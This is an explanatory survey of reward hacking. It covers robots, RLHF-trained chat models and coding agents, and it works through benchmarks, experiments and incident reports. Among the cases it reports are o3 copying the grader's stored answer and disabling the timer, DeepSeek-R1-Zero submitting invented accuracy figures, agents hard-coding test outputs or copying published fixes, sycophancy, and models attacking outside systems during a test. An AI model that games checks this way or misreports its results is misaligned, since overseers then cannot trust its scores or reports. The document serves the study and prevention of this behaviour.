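| Link that failed | Language case | Embodied or physical case |
|---|---|---|
| Stated task | Letter scored partly on positive words fills up with superlatives | Robot arm flips a brick instead of stacking it |
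| Observation or sensor | Agent alters the timer that measures its performance | Claw blocks the camera's view and seems to grasp an object |
| Human or learned judge | Model steers every story to a wedding party | Robot opens the wrong drawer and scores well |
| Automatic check | Program stores the expected answers | Evolved circuit picks up stray radio signals and passes a brief test |
| Simulator or software environment | Agent replaces a system program with its own version | Hide-and-seek agents ride on boxes, using a physics flaw |
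| Reward mechanism | Agent rewrites the checker so that everything passes | Empty |

The letter, the stored answers and the rewritten checker come from *RH-Detect*. The timer and the replaced system program are kinds of hack that Bercovich and colleagues recorded. Dharna and colleagues retell the wedding-party example, which came from a language model that OpenAI researchers had trained too hard to score well on a learned model of positive sentiment. Luo and colleagues observed the wrong-drawer example, with a visual reward model as the judge. The brick example comes from Krakovna and colleagues.

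Each case belongs in the row for the link that would have had to work differently for the score to be right. In the stated-task row, every link after the statement worked. The arm earned reward for the height of the brick's underside, and flipping the brick raised that side. In the environment row, the agent also achieves the stated result, as the hide-and-seek agents did when they reached their opponents, but by a move the designers had assumed was impossible.

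The observation and judge rows differ in whether the evidence was good enough. People watching the claw could not judge depth from their single viewing angle, so even a careful viewer might have been fooled. The reward model that scored the drawer robot received camera frames showing which drawer had opened, but still gave the run a high score. An automatic check fails when it tests too little. The circuit was supposed to produce a steady signal, but the test sampled its output for only two milliseconds, during which the amplified radio signals looked stable enough. In the last row, the scoring may have been sound until the agent changed it.

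The empty cell means that these sources describe no observed case. Amodei and colleagues discuss a hypothetical agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score in a board game. One likely reason for the lack of observed cases is that a robot in training usually controls only its own joints while a separate computer works out the reward, whereas a coding agent often works in the same file system as the program that grades it.

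The closest published scheme is probably in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail. It separates exploits of learned rewards, test suites and the environment in which code runs. Its fourth kind, neglect of qualities that nobody measures, would belong in the stated-task row. It has no separate category for sensors, which matter much more once a system has a body.

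### Cases that fit two rows

The claw could also go in the judge row. The people comparing clips did give the wrong verdict, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses the claw alongside language models that exploit learned rewards. Observation still seems the better choice because the judges did not have to change. OpenAI added visual cues that made depth easier to estimate, and reported that this dealt with the problem.

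This kind of reasoning can mislead, however, because the easiest repair is sometimes at a different link from the fault. In another case from Dharna and colleagues, one language model wrote programming puzzles and a second, acting as judge, labelled the skills that each puzzle required. The first model began adding comments that claimed skills the code didn't use, and the judge copied those claims into its labels. The fault was in the judge, which could have read the code, but the researchers solved the problem by removing the comments from what it saw.

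An agent trained on the dungeon game NetHack is harder to classify. Its task was to reach a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a mould that causes hallucinations, which in this game make monsters look like other characters. Eventually a monster next to the agent looked like the Oracle, and the program recorded a success. The observation was false, and the check was flawed because it accepted the Oracle's appearance as proof that the agent had reached her. Fixing either one would have prevented the exploit, so the case belongs in both rows. It doesn't belong in the environment row, because hallucination is an intended part of the game.

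Dharna and colleagues use a simpler division, between flawed rewards and loosely constrained environments, and they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". In their clearest example, agents training to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II learned to run outside the area where the training software controlled them, because the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well. Dharna and colleagues count this as an environmental weakness because the researchers fixed it by changing how the area's boundary worked. They write that the same behaviour would have counted as hacking the reward function if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for handing over control.

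If teams classify exploits by repair, two of them could see identical behaviour and classify it differently. Classifying by which link failed is more consistent here. The battles really were won, by a route that nobody had meant to leave open, so the case belongs in the environment row whichever repair the team chooses.

The question doesn't settle every case. The CoastRunners boat circled because it was rewarded for hitting targets, and the game worked as its makers intended, which favours the stated-task row. But Dharna and colleagues point out that the boat probably would not have circled on a track without the lagoon, so a designer who inspected the reward alone might have missed the problem.

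### Was the exploit learned or found on the spot?

Knowing which link failed doesn't tell us how the system came to exploit it. In some cases, such as the boat and the claw, training reinforced the behaviour over many attempts. In others, including the hacks in *Terminal Wrench*, the system found the loophole while working on a single task, and the system itself didn't change. Bercovich and colleagues added an instruction to each task telling the agent to look for ways to pass the check without solving the task as intended. Their collection shows what models can do when asked, but it is little evidence of how often they would do it unprompted.

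The difference affects what a developer should do. Closing the loophole protects the task in either case, but a policy that learned to cheat during training may still cheat elsewhere.

Training on a learned reward can amplify a mistake that the policy was already making. In Luo and colleagues' drawer experiments, the robot opened the wrong drawer in 14.1 percent of runs before any training on the learned reward. Training on that reward raised the rate by about 11 percentage points, while training on the simulator's own record of task completion left it roughly unchanged.

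An exploit found during a single task may reflect earlier training, as METR inferred from its own cases. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests this by comparing sibling models on tool-use tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that DeepSeek-V3 exploited these tasks at a rate of 0.6 percent, compared with 13.9 percent for R1-Zero, a version tuned with reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this evidence suggestive, which seems right because the comparison covers only one model family. Still, the difference in rates makes it hard to regard such exploits as purely improvised during the task.

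Search programs fall somewhere in between. Dharna and colleagues describe one, Rainbow Teaming, that looked for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely. It kept the prompts that a reward model scored highly and altered them to produce new ones. Some prompts scored highly because they caused the reward model to misclassify safe responses as unsafe, and these filled up the collection. As in training, selection favoured the exploit over many rounds, but it acted on the collection of prompts rather than on a policy.

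### Did the system show that it knew?

Exploits also differ in whether the system showed that it knew the behaviour was unwanted. It might say so in its chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before it answers), admit it when asked, or try to hide what it did. The Wordle agent's invented guesses are fairly good evidence that it knew, because they would serve little purpose if reading the answer were allowed.

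A misleading result is much weaker evidence of deception. The training only made the claw's movements more common when people preferred the resulting clips. It would have produced the same pose in a policy with no notion of a viewer, and nothing in the published account suggests that this policy had one. Dharna and colleagues nevertheless write of a model learning "to deceptively shape" what a person sees.

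A chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is also weak evidence that the model didn't know it was cheating. Wang and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models often failed to mention hints they had used to reach an answer. The distinction is therefore based only on what a system showed. In *Terminal Wrench*, the agent is instructed to bypass the check, so it almost certainly knows it is doing so, but this doesn't show whether it would have gone against a user's wishes.

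The two distinctions can combine in any way. A model can explicitly admit to a habit that training reinforced, or it can stumble on a loophole in a single task without any sign of having noticed.

### Where the published schemes disagree

Papers disagree most about what counts as tampering. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts it with *reward gaming*, in which the reward function itself mistakenly gives bad behaviour a high score. The paper divides tampering by what the agent interferes with: the feedback that trains the reward model, the observation the model reads, the code that implements the model, or the machine register that holds the result. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also excludes gaming and limits tampering to improper influence on the reward process. *RH-Detect* counts only direct changes to the scoring mechanism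 as tampering.

On the broader definition, tampering covers all of the reward-mechanism row and part of the observation row. An agent that alters a timer changes the information that reaches the scorer, as does a robot that covers its own camera, although Amodei and colleagues would list a robot that shuts its eyes under partially observed goals. The claw is a borderline case because it left the camera working and only moved in front of it. Every movement a robot makes changes what its camera records, so the term would be useless if it included all of them.

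Papers also differ on where hard-coded answers belong. *RH-Detect* calls them evaluation gaming. Wang and colleagues call them environment-level exploitation because the agent is optimising against a fixed verifier, although their table lists verifiers at the evaluator level. The automatic-check row seems more natural, because an agent can store the expected outputs without touching anything outside its own program. *RH-Detect* treats sycophancy as a separate category, while Wang and colleagues split it between stock phrases of agreement, at the feature level, and arguments built to suit the user's beliefs, at the representation level. Both kinds work by winning a judge's approval, so they share a row here.

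Even within *RH-Detect*, similar edits have different labels. Modifying a test is labeled evaluation gaming in records from one source dataset, while removing a check from a test file is labeled reward tampering in records from another. Patching the program that runs the tests is labeled environment exploitation. The synthesis above puts any edit to the code that computes the score in the reward-mechanism row.

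These labels affect how far a result generalises. *RH-Detect* measured detection of reward tampering on 334 examples, all from one dataset built on a single arithmetic game. Half of them were honest runs included for comparison. In every tampering run, the agent had removed the same line from the same test file.

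## What have language models done when people or learned judges score them?

People who compare two answers often spend only a minute or so on them. They can see at once whether an answer is long, confident or agreeable, but finding a factual error may take research. RLHF can therefore end up rewarding the qualities that are easy to see.

### Length and style

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models against reward models fitted to three datasets: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on a technical question site (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between chatbot replies (RLCD). Answers grew longer on all three, and on WebGPT the average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

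They then grouped answers of similar length and checked whether the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, the reward had hardly risen within groups, and about 98 percent of the gain came from the shift to longer answers. The share was about 73 percent on RLCD and 47 percent on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training.

Singhal and colleagues also trained a policy without a reward model, rewarding it only for approaching a target length. On the WebGPT dataset, language models acting as judges preferred its answers to the starting policy's 56 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for ordinary RLHF. On the other two datasets, the two methods' win rates were within a percentage point of each other. The judges may favour length, but that can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave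 longer WebGPT answers than the length reward did, and these won only 48 percent of comparisons. Training for length under a KL penalty may have taught the model to add useful detail.

The length bias came mainly from the reward models. The preference data leaned only slightly towards longer answers, but the WebGPT reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72. When the researchers balanced the data by length, the correlation fell to just below zero and accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, so the original model had apparently learned little apart from length.

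Developers have since tried to remove this bias, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer and a padded version of the correct answer. When the answers were of similar length, the oldest model did no better than chance at picking the correct one, but it usually scored the padded correct answer above the wrong one. Several newer models picked the correct answer less often when it was padded. All five scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percent on average.

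A penalty on length can make this second bias worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against one of the newer reward models and subtracted points for every token, running each setting four times. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 percent. RLHF without the penalty changed neither figure, so the penalty was the cause.

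Lamparth and colleagues think that once longer answers stopped earning more reward, training pushed the model towards confidence, which reward models also tend to overrate. That is plausible, but a model trained to be brief might also leave out reasoning that would have helped it answer. The model probably kept its knowledge, since its score on a multiple-choice test did not change.

They also proved that scoring a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction has removed a bias or moved it elsewhere. To find out, a developer has to optimise against the corrected reward and measure what else changes in the answers. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a shift.

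Style also affects human votes. LMArena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer. In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second but dropped to fifth when the site adjusted for features such as length and formatting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The drop suggests that presentation won some votes. It doesn't show which rewards Meta used or whether the voters would have regretted their choices.

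### Sycophancy

Raters also tend to favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes a study by Sharma and colleagues of human preferences that Anthropic had published. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

Agreement becomes more common under weak optimisation when its mean reward is above average. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a reward model will learn to score it that way. Suppose a user has stated a false belief. Pair each response that agrees with each response that corrects the user, and let $P$ be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing one. The quantity that matters is the average log-odds over these pairs:

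$$B = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

If $B$ is positive, a reward model that fits the raters' preferences perfectly gives agreement the higher mean reward.

A reward model can favour correction even when raters usually prefer agreement, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild ones for agreement. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, where that answer is dangerous. They choose agreement in about 54 percent of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are about 0.41 in each of the first nine pairs and −4.60 in the tenth, so $B$ is about −0.09 and the reward model slightly favours correction.

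Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because a supportive answer feels kinder or because raters share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They have not tested this conjecture.

They measured how often existing reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. Since correction scored higher on most prompts, these results don't imply that RLHF must increase sycophancy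 overall. Still, the RLHF-trained model they tested was more sycophantic than it had been before RLHF.

Fein and colleagues took questions that their reward models could already answer and added a user message suggesting a wrong answer. The reward models then favored the wrong answer in 24 to 63 percent of cases. The oldest model did worst, but one of the newer ones reached 58 percent. The researchers tried to remove the bias by deleting the direction in the models' internal activity that tracked agreement. This also made the reward models less likely to favor the user's answer when it was right, or caused other problems.

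In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a widely used chat model, after the model became so sycophantic that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI report that attributes regressions of this sort to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. This is the company's own diagnosis rather than the result of a controlled experiment, but if that is what happened, GPT-4o is a case of reward hacking under human feedback that got past OpenAI's own checks.

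### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training against an imperfect judge makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In one task, the model answered a two-choice question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

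The researchers recruited 35 people to judge the reading answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 computer science and engineering students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The readers could consult the passage, and the students could run the programs on their own tests. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after training.

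They trained two policies for the reading task, one with a reward model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other with a reward model fitted to votes on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena). The programming policy had no reward model. It was rewarded for passing the two easiest unit tests for each problem, so strictly it was trained on an automatic check, though one designed to imitate a person in a hurry.

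| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after (%) | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The evaluators approved more outputs after training in all three cases, by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the first case they did worse than they would have by guessing. The trained reading models argued more consistently for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence for them. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, and its incorrect programs could pass every test an evaluator thought to write. As with the robot claw, none of this requires an intention to mislead.

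Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found in the published code that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage. The policy received only a few hundred tokens of it, which by their estimate left 86 to 88 percent of questions unanswerable. The policy and the reward models therefore had little basis for choosing or scoring an answer except how plausible it sounded. When the researchers reran the experiment, the policy chose the same answer letter about 98 percent of the time.

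Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with Chatbot Arena votes, but gave both models the full passage, used a newer Llama and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent as the reward increased. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but the earlier fall in accuracy must also have depended on something else in the original set-up.

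Wen and colleagues replied, in a response printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, that many training systems cut long inputs and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. They compared the reward model to people who have too little time to check a long article. The comparison fits much human feedback, but a person with three minutes and the passage can still check part of an answer, which this reward model had no way to do.

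The critics did not repeat the human study, and they retrained only one of the three policies. They found milder faults in the programming task, where about 30 percent of the problem descriptions were cut short and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code. They said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the programming result. The original policies did mislead people, but the reading results show what happens when a judge has no access to the facts, so they are weak evidence about RLHF with a better-informed judge.

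### The goblins

A reward for style can also have unintended effects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces to such a reward the habit several of the company's models had of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 percent more often and "gremlin" 52 percent more often.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, nearly 80 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI compared outputs from training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the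 Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs that mentioned the creatures higher.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes this reward as a reward model, but OpenAI's post does not say whether it was based on human comparisons, another model's verdicts or something else.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training the creature words increased by nearly the same proportion when the instructions were absent. Some of the model's outputs also became example answers for later fine-tuning, which reinforced the pattern. OpenAI found many creature mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality but still used the words more than its predecessor.

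OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to avoid mentioning creatures unless they were clearly relevant. PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI* notes that Wired reported the instruction before OpenAI had explained it.

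OpenAI did not report the most direct test, which would have been to retrain a model without the reward. But the comparison of rewards is consistent with the rise during training, and mentions fell after the company withdrew the personality. The harm was trivial, but a less conspicuous habit could spread through training data in the same way and might take much longer to notice.

### Is it an exploit if people prefer it?

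Some of these models may be giving people what they like. Singhal and colleagues accept that rewarding length may be legitimate, because longer answers can be more informative. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as "a feature of the preference distribution" rather than a failure of reward modelling. If people prefer long, agreeable answers, a reward model that scores such answers highly is accurate.

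Whether flattery that raters prefer counts as reward hacking depends on why the developer collected the preferences. If the aim was a chatbot that people enjoy, flattery may achieve it. If the developer used approval as a sign of accurate help, a flattering falsehood is reward hacking even when the reward model predicts the raters perfectly. Wen and colleagues' evaluators clearly had good reason to want the truth, since they earned \$3 for judging an answer to a reading question correctly and \$1.50 for judging it incorrectly. They approved wrong answers by mistake. It is harder to tell what someone wants when they share a poem and ask for an opinion.

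Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same choices, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't identify the right one. For example, if thorough answers are usually long, the choices may not show whether the raters cared about thoroughness or length.

Experiments that change one thing at a time could show whether raters are being misled or have a real preference. To test length, researchers can pad an answer without adding information, much as Fein and colleagues did for reward models, and ask people to choose between the two versions. If people still pick the padded version, length is misleading them. If they pick longer answers only when the extra text is useful, length was a reasonable signal. For sycophancy, the best test would be to show raters what is wrong with the answer they chose, or give them time and sources, and ask again.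 Raters who change their minds had been misled. Those who still want the flattering answer have a real preference for it, although a developer might reasonably refuse to provide it. Asking users some weeks later whether they were glad they followed the advice would also help.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, look for reward hacking inside the trained model. They compare the model's responses before and after RLHF, reconstruct a reward that would explain the change, and break that reward down into interpretable features. They report identifying the features behind reward hacking with more than 90 percent precision. However, the method flags features that contribute unusually strongly to the reward on examples already labelled as hacks, so someone must first decide whether a long or agreeable answer is a hack.

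## What have language agents done when tests and programs score them?

Before OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, METR tested an early version on HCAST, a broad collection of software tasks, and RE-Bench, a smaller set of AI research problems. METR found reward hacking in 0.7 percent of o3's runs on HCAST and about 30 percent of its runs on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every run.

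METR suggests several reasons for the gap. On RE-Bench, o3 could read the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have made attempts more likely. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different supporting software. METR also searched for cheating differently on the two suites, and thinks it may have missed a good deal of cheating.

In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring software worked out the correct answer, ran and timed o3's program, and compared the two results. o3's program skipped the calculation and returned the correct answer, which it found stored in the scoring software that had called it. It also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the chip to finish, so it appeared to run almost instantly. Copying the answer exploited a check that left the answer accessible to the program,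 while disabling the wait was reward tampering.

METR asked o3 ten times whether one of its cheating plans followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes.

METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It added different instructions to one RE-Bench task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often the model's first response set out a plan to reward hack. Rogero reproduces the results.

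| Added instruction | Runs with a plan to reward hack (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| To use only approaches that the designer probably had in mind | 95 |
| Not to cheat | 80 |
| Not to reward hack | 70 |
| To take no shortcuts, because the code will help Alzheimer's researchers | 70 |

Twenty runs are too few to rank these instructions. A result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 46 and 88 percent. But twenty runs are enough to show whether an instruction nearly eliminated cheating, and none of these did. METR cautions that o3 could probably detect that the Alzheimer's scenario was contrived, so it might behave differently if the stakes seemed real.

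METR pays people more for higher scores on its tasks, but it knows of only one person who cheated in this way. However, people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

Rogero cites two studies that support METR's suspicion that training with automatic checks was responsible. In one, OpenAI researchers published reasoning that the company's models had written during training, including the line "We can circumvent verify to always return true." In the other, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety lab, fine-tuned o3 on assumptions about what its users wanted and what the grading program would reward, then tested cases where the two conflicted. o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward, increasingly so as its training progressed.

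### Cheating when an honest solution exists

Kunvar Thaman designed the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) to look for the kind of exploits that METR came across while measuring something else. Its agents can run commands, write Python, and read and write files. The tasks involve processing data, searching logs, speeding up code, and rebuilding records from several files. Every task can be solved honestly, but the agents may come across shortcuts like those in ordinary test environments.

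A grader that the agent cannot access recomputes the correct answers. A separate program applies fixed rules to the log of every command and file access to decide whether the agent cheated. A run can therefore count as an exploit even if its answers are correct.

In one task, the agent had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte service log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. o3 listed the files in its folder, found the grader's file containing the finished list, and copied it in two steps. In another task, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small machine-learning model. It read the submission checker, which never opened the model file, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Among models that showed their reasoning, 72 percent of exploits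 came with an explicit justification.

Thaman tested 13 models on standard tasks and on harder versions that had more data, tighter limits and extra hidden checks, but the same shortcuts. The table gives results for seven of the models.

| Model | Standard tasks solved (%) | Exploit rate, standard (%) | Exploit rate, harder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |
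| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8 | 0.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.5 | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2 | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 87.9 | 11.8 | 19.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2 | 13.9 | 22.3 |

The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share an architecture and pretraining data. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, with programmed checks as the reward. After pretraining, DeepSeek trained V3 mainly by fine-tuning it on example answers. The paper's sample sizes imply about 275 scored runs per model, so V3 cheated about twice and R1-Zero about 38 times, a gap too large for chance to explain.

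The paper also reports the gap in all four task families, but this breakdown deserves less weight. It gives V3 an exploit rate between 0.4 and 0.8 percent in each family, yet with samples of this size, a single exploit in a family would make the rate more than 1 percent.

Thaman calls the comparison observational because the two models differ in everything that followed pretraining. The difference in their rates may come from reinforcement learning teaching R1-Zero to cheat or from fine-tuning teaching V3 not to. Other developers' models show a similar pattern. Among OpenAI's models, the exploit rate rises from 0.9 percent for GPT-4o to 11.8 percent for o3, which got far more of its training from reinforcement learning. But the two Claude 4.5 models were also trained partly with reinforcement learning and had no exploits on the standard tasks, so it doesn't inevitably produce a high rate.

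### Impossible tasks and hidden tests

ImpossibleBench (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives models coding tasks with tests that no honest solution can pass. Any model that passes must have cheated, so the pass rate is also the cheating rate, and no one has to read the code to judge the model's intentions. As the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* points out, this measures whether a model can fabricate a pass when no honest solution exists, which may differ from how often it would cheat when one does.

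SpecBench (2026), by Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, compares visible tests with hidden ones. Its 30 tasks range from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent can run the visible tests as it works, and the researchers then run hidden tests that combine the same features in more realistic ways. Their measure is

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passes. A program that really does what the specification asks should have a gap of zero.

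According to The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026), every leading model passed nearly all the visible tests and consistently did worse on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table that matched test inputs to their expected outputs, the Fibonacci shortcut on a far larger scale. Other failures were subtle bugs. Both kinds of failure contribute to the gap between visible and hidden test scores, so the gap is better evidence that passing visible tests proves little than of how often agents cheat.

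### Closing the loopholes

Thaman made the environment harder to exploit by limiting which files agents could read, protecting the files used for scoring, rejecting malformed output, checking each step and randomising intermediate results. Averaged over all the models, these changes cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. On its own, stricter protection of the scoring process cut exploits by 41.5 percent, and limiting file access cut them by 36.9 percent. Once o3 could no longer reach the grader's files, it solved the log task without an exploit.

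These repairs are easy to make, but Thaman says that few public benchmarks make them. They also work only against exploits that somebody has anticipated. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the AI company Poolside reports that its coding agent was copying solutions from the stored history of the software it was supposed to fix. After removing that history, the company found several more layers of exploits. It could not remove the deepest ones by repairing the benchmark, because they relied on tools that the agent needed for its work, such as web search.

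Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured how much copying can raise a score. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the company's audit of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems that programmers have already solved. An auditing model judged that Opus had retrieved the published fix in 63 percent of its successful solutions. When Cursor sealed the software's history and restricted internet access, Opus's score fell sharply. Finding an existing fix would usually be sensible in ordinary work, but it counts as cheating here because the benchmark is meant to measure whether the agent can work out the fix itself.

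Agents can also try to get around blocks. Rogero reports that when Alibaba's Qwen team stopped agents from using certain commands to reach the code-hosting site GitHub, the agents tried other commands.

### Telling agents what counts as cheating

Instructions worked better in later experiments than in METR's. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, leaving only 26.1 percent of the tasks solved honestly. Many models searched the web for published solutions, and some read the answers from the testing system.

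Kouremetis then told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and, in the strictest version, listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant failure. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt, but they shifted from searching the web to probing the testing system. Kouremetis also reports that four models cheated more after a warning. Judging by the totals, though, each model attempted each task only once under each prompt. With 23 runs per model under each prompt, some of those increases could easily be due to chance.

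The improvement over METR's result may come from more specific instructions. "Please do not cheat" helps only if the model counts the shortcut as cheating. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, tested this by telling OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess. Astra used a chess engine installed on its computer in all 20 games. Hoang then defined "your own ability" as what the model could work out through its own reasoning, and Astra did not use the engine in any of the next five games.

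Five games is a small sample, but a drop from 20 out of 20 to none out of five is very unlikely to be chance. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have counted the engine as part of its ability. That seems fair, but none of Astra's final answers disclosed that it had used the engine, and a player who thought engines were allowed would have had little reason to leave that out.

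A list of forbidden methods can't include exploits that its author hasn't thought of. To study this, Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, plants exploits in command-line tasks, where software can detect their use, and varies how much information about them the prompt includes.

Other agents' behaviour may affect whether an agent cheats as much as its instructions do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33 percent cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 percent cheated.

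Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen only an empty record. The agents were not trained between the two problems, so they were responding to what they had seen. A developer who runs many agents together may therefore need to remove a cheat from the shared record as well as reject it.

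### The record in 2026

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covers tests from February and March. Rogero cites its finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at an early version of a task set called MirrorCode, often through elaborate efforts to obtain the grading material. The figure includes hacking attempts that failed. Thaman recorded a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 on standard tasks, but the models, tasks and definitions differ, so the two figures don't show a change over time.

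In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same software. METR concluded that the results were not a robust measure of the model's ability. Counting the exploits as successes would have overstated that ability, but counting them as failures could have understated it, since the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating.

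The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for cheating in its own cybersecurity evaluations, which require a model to break into a simulated system while staying within set limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it examined sometimes tried to exceed those limits, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking a machine that was not the target. The most persistent attempt came on a task that was impossible to solve because AISI had misconfigured it.

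Rogero reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models attacked systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on a test they were taking.

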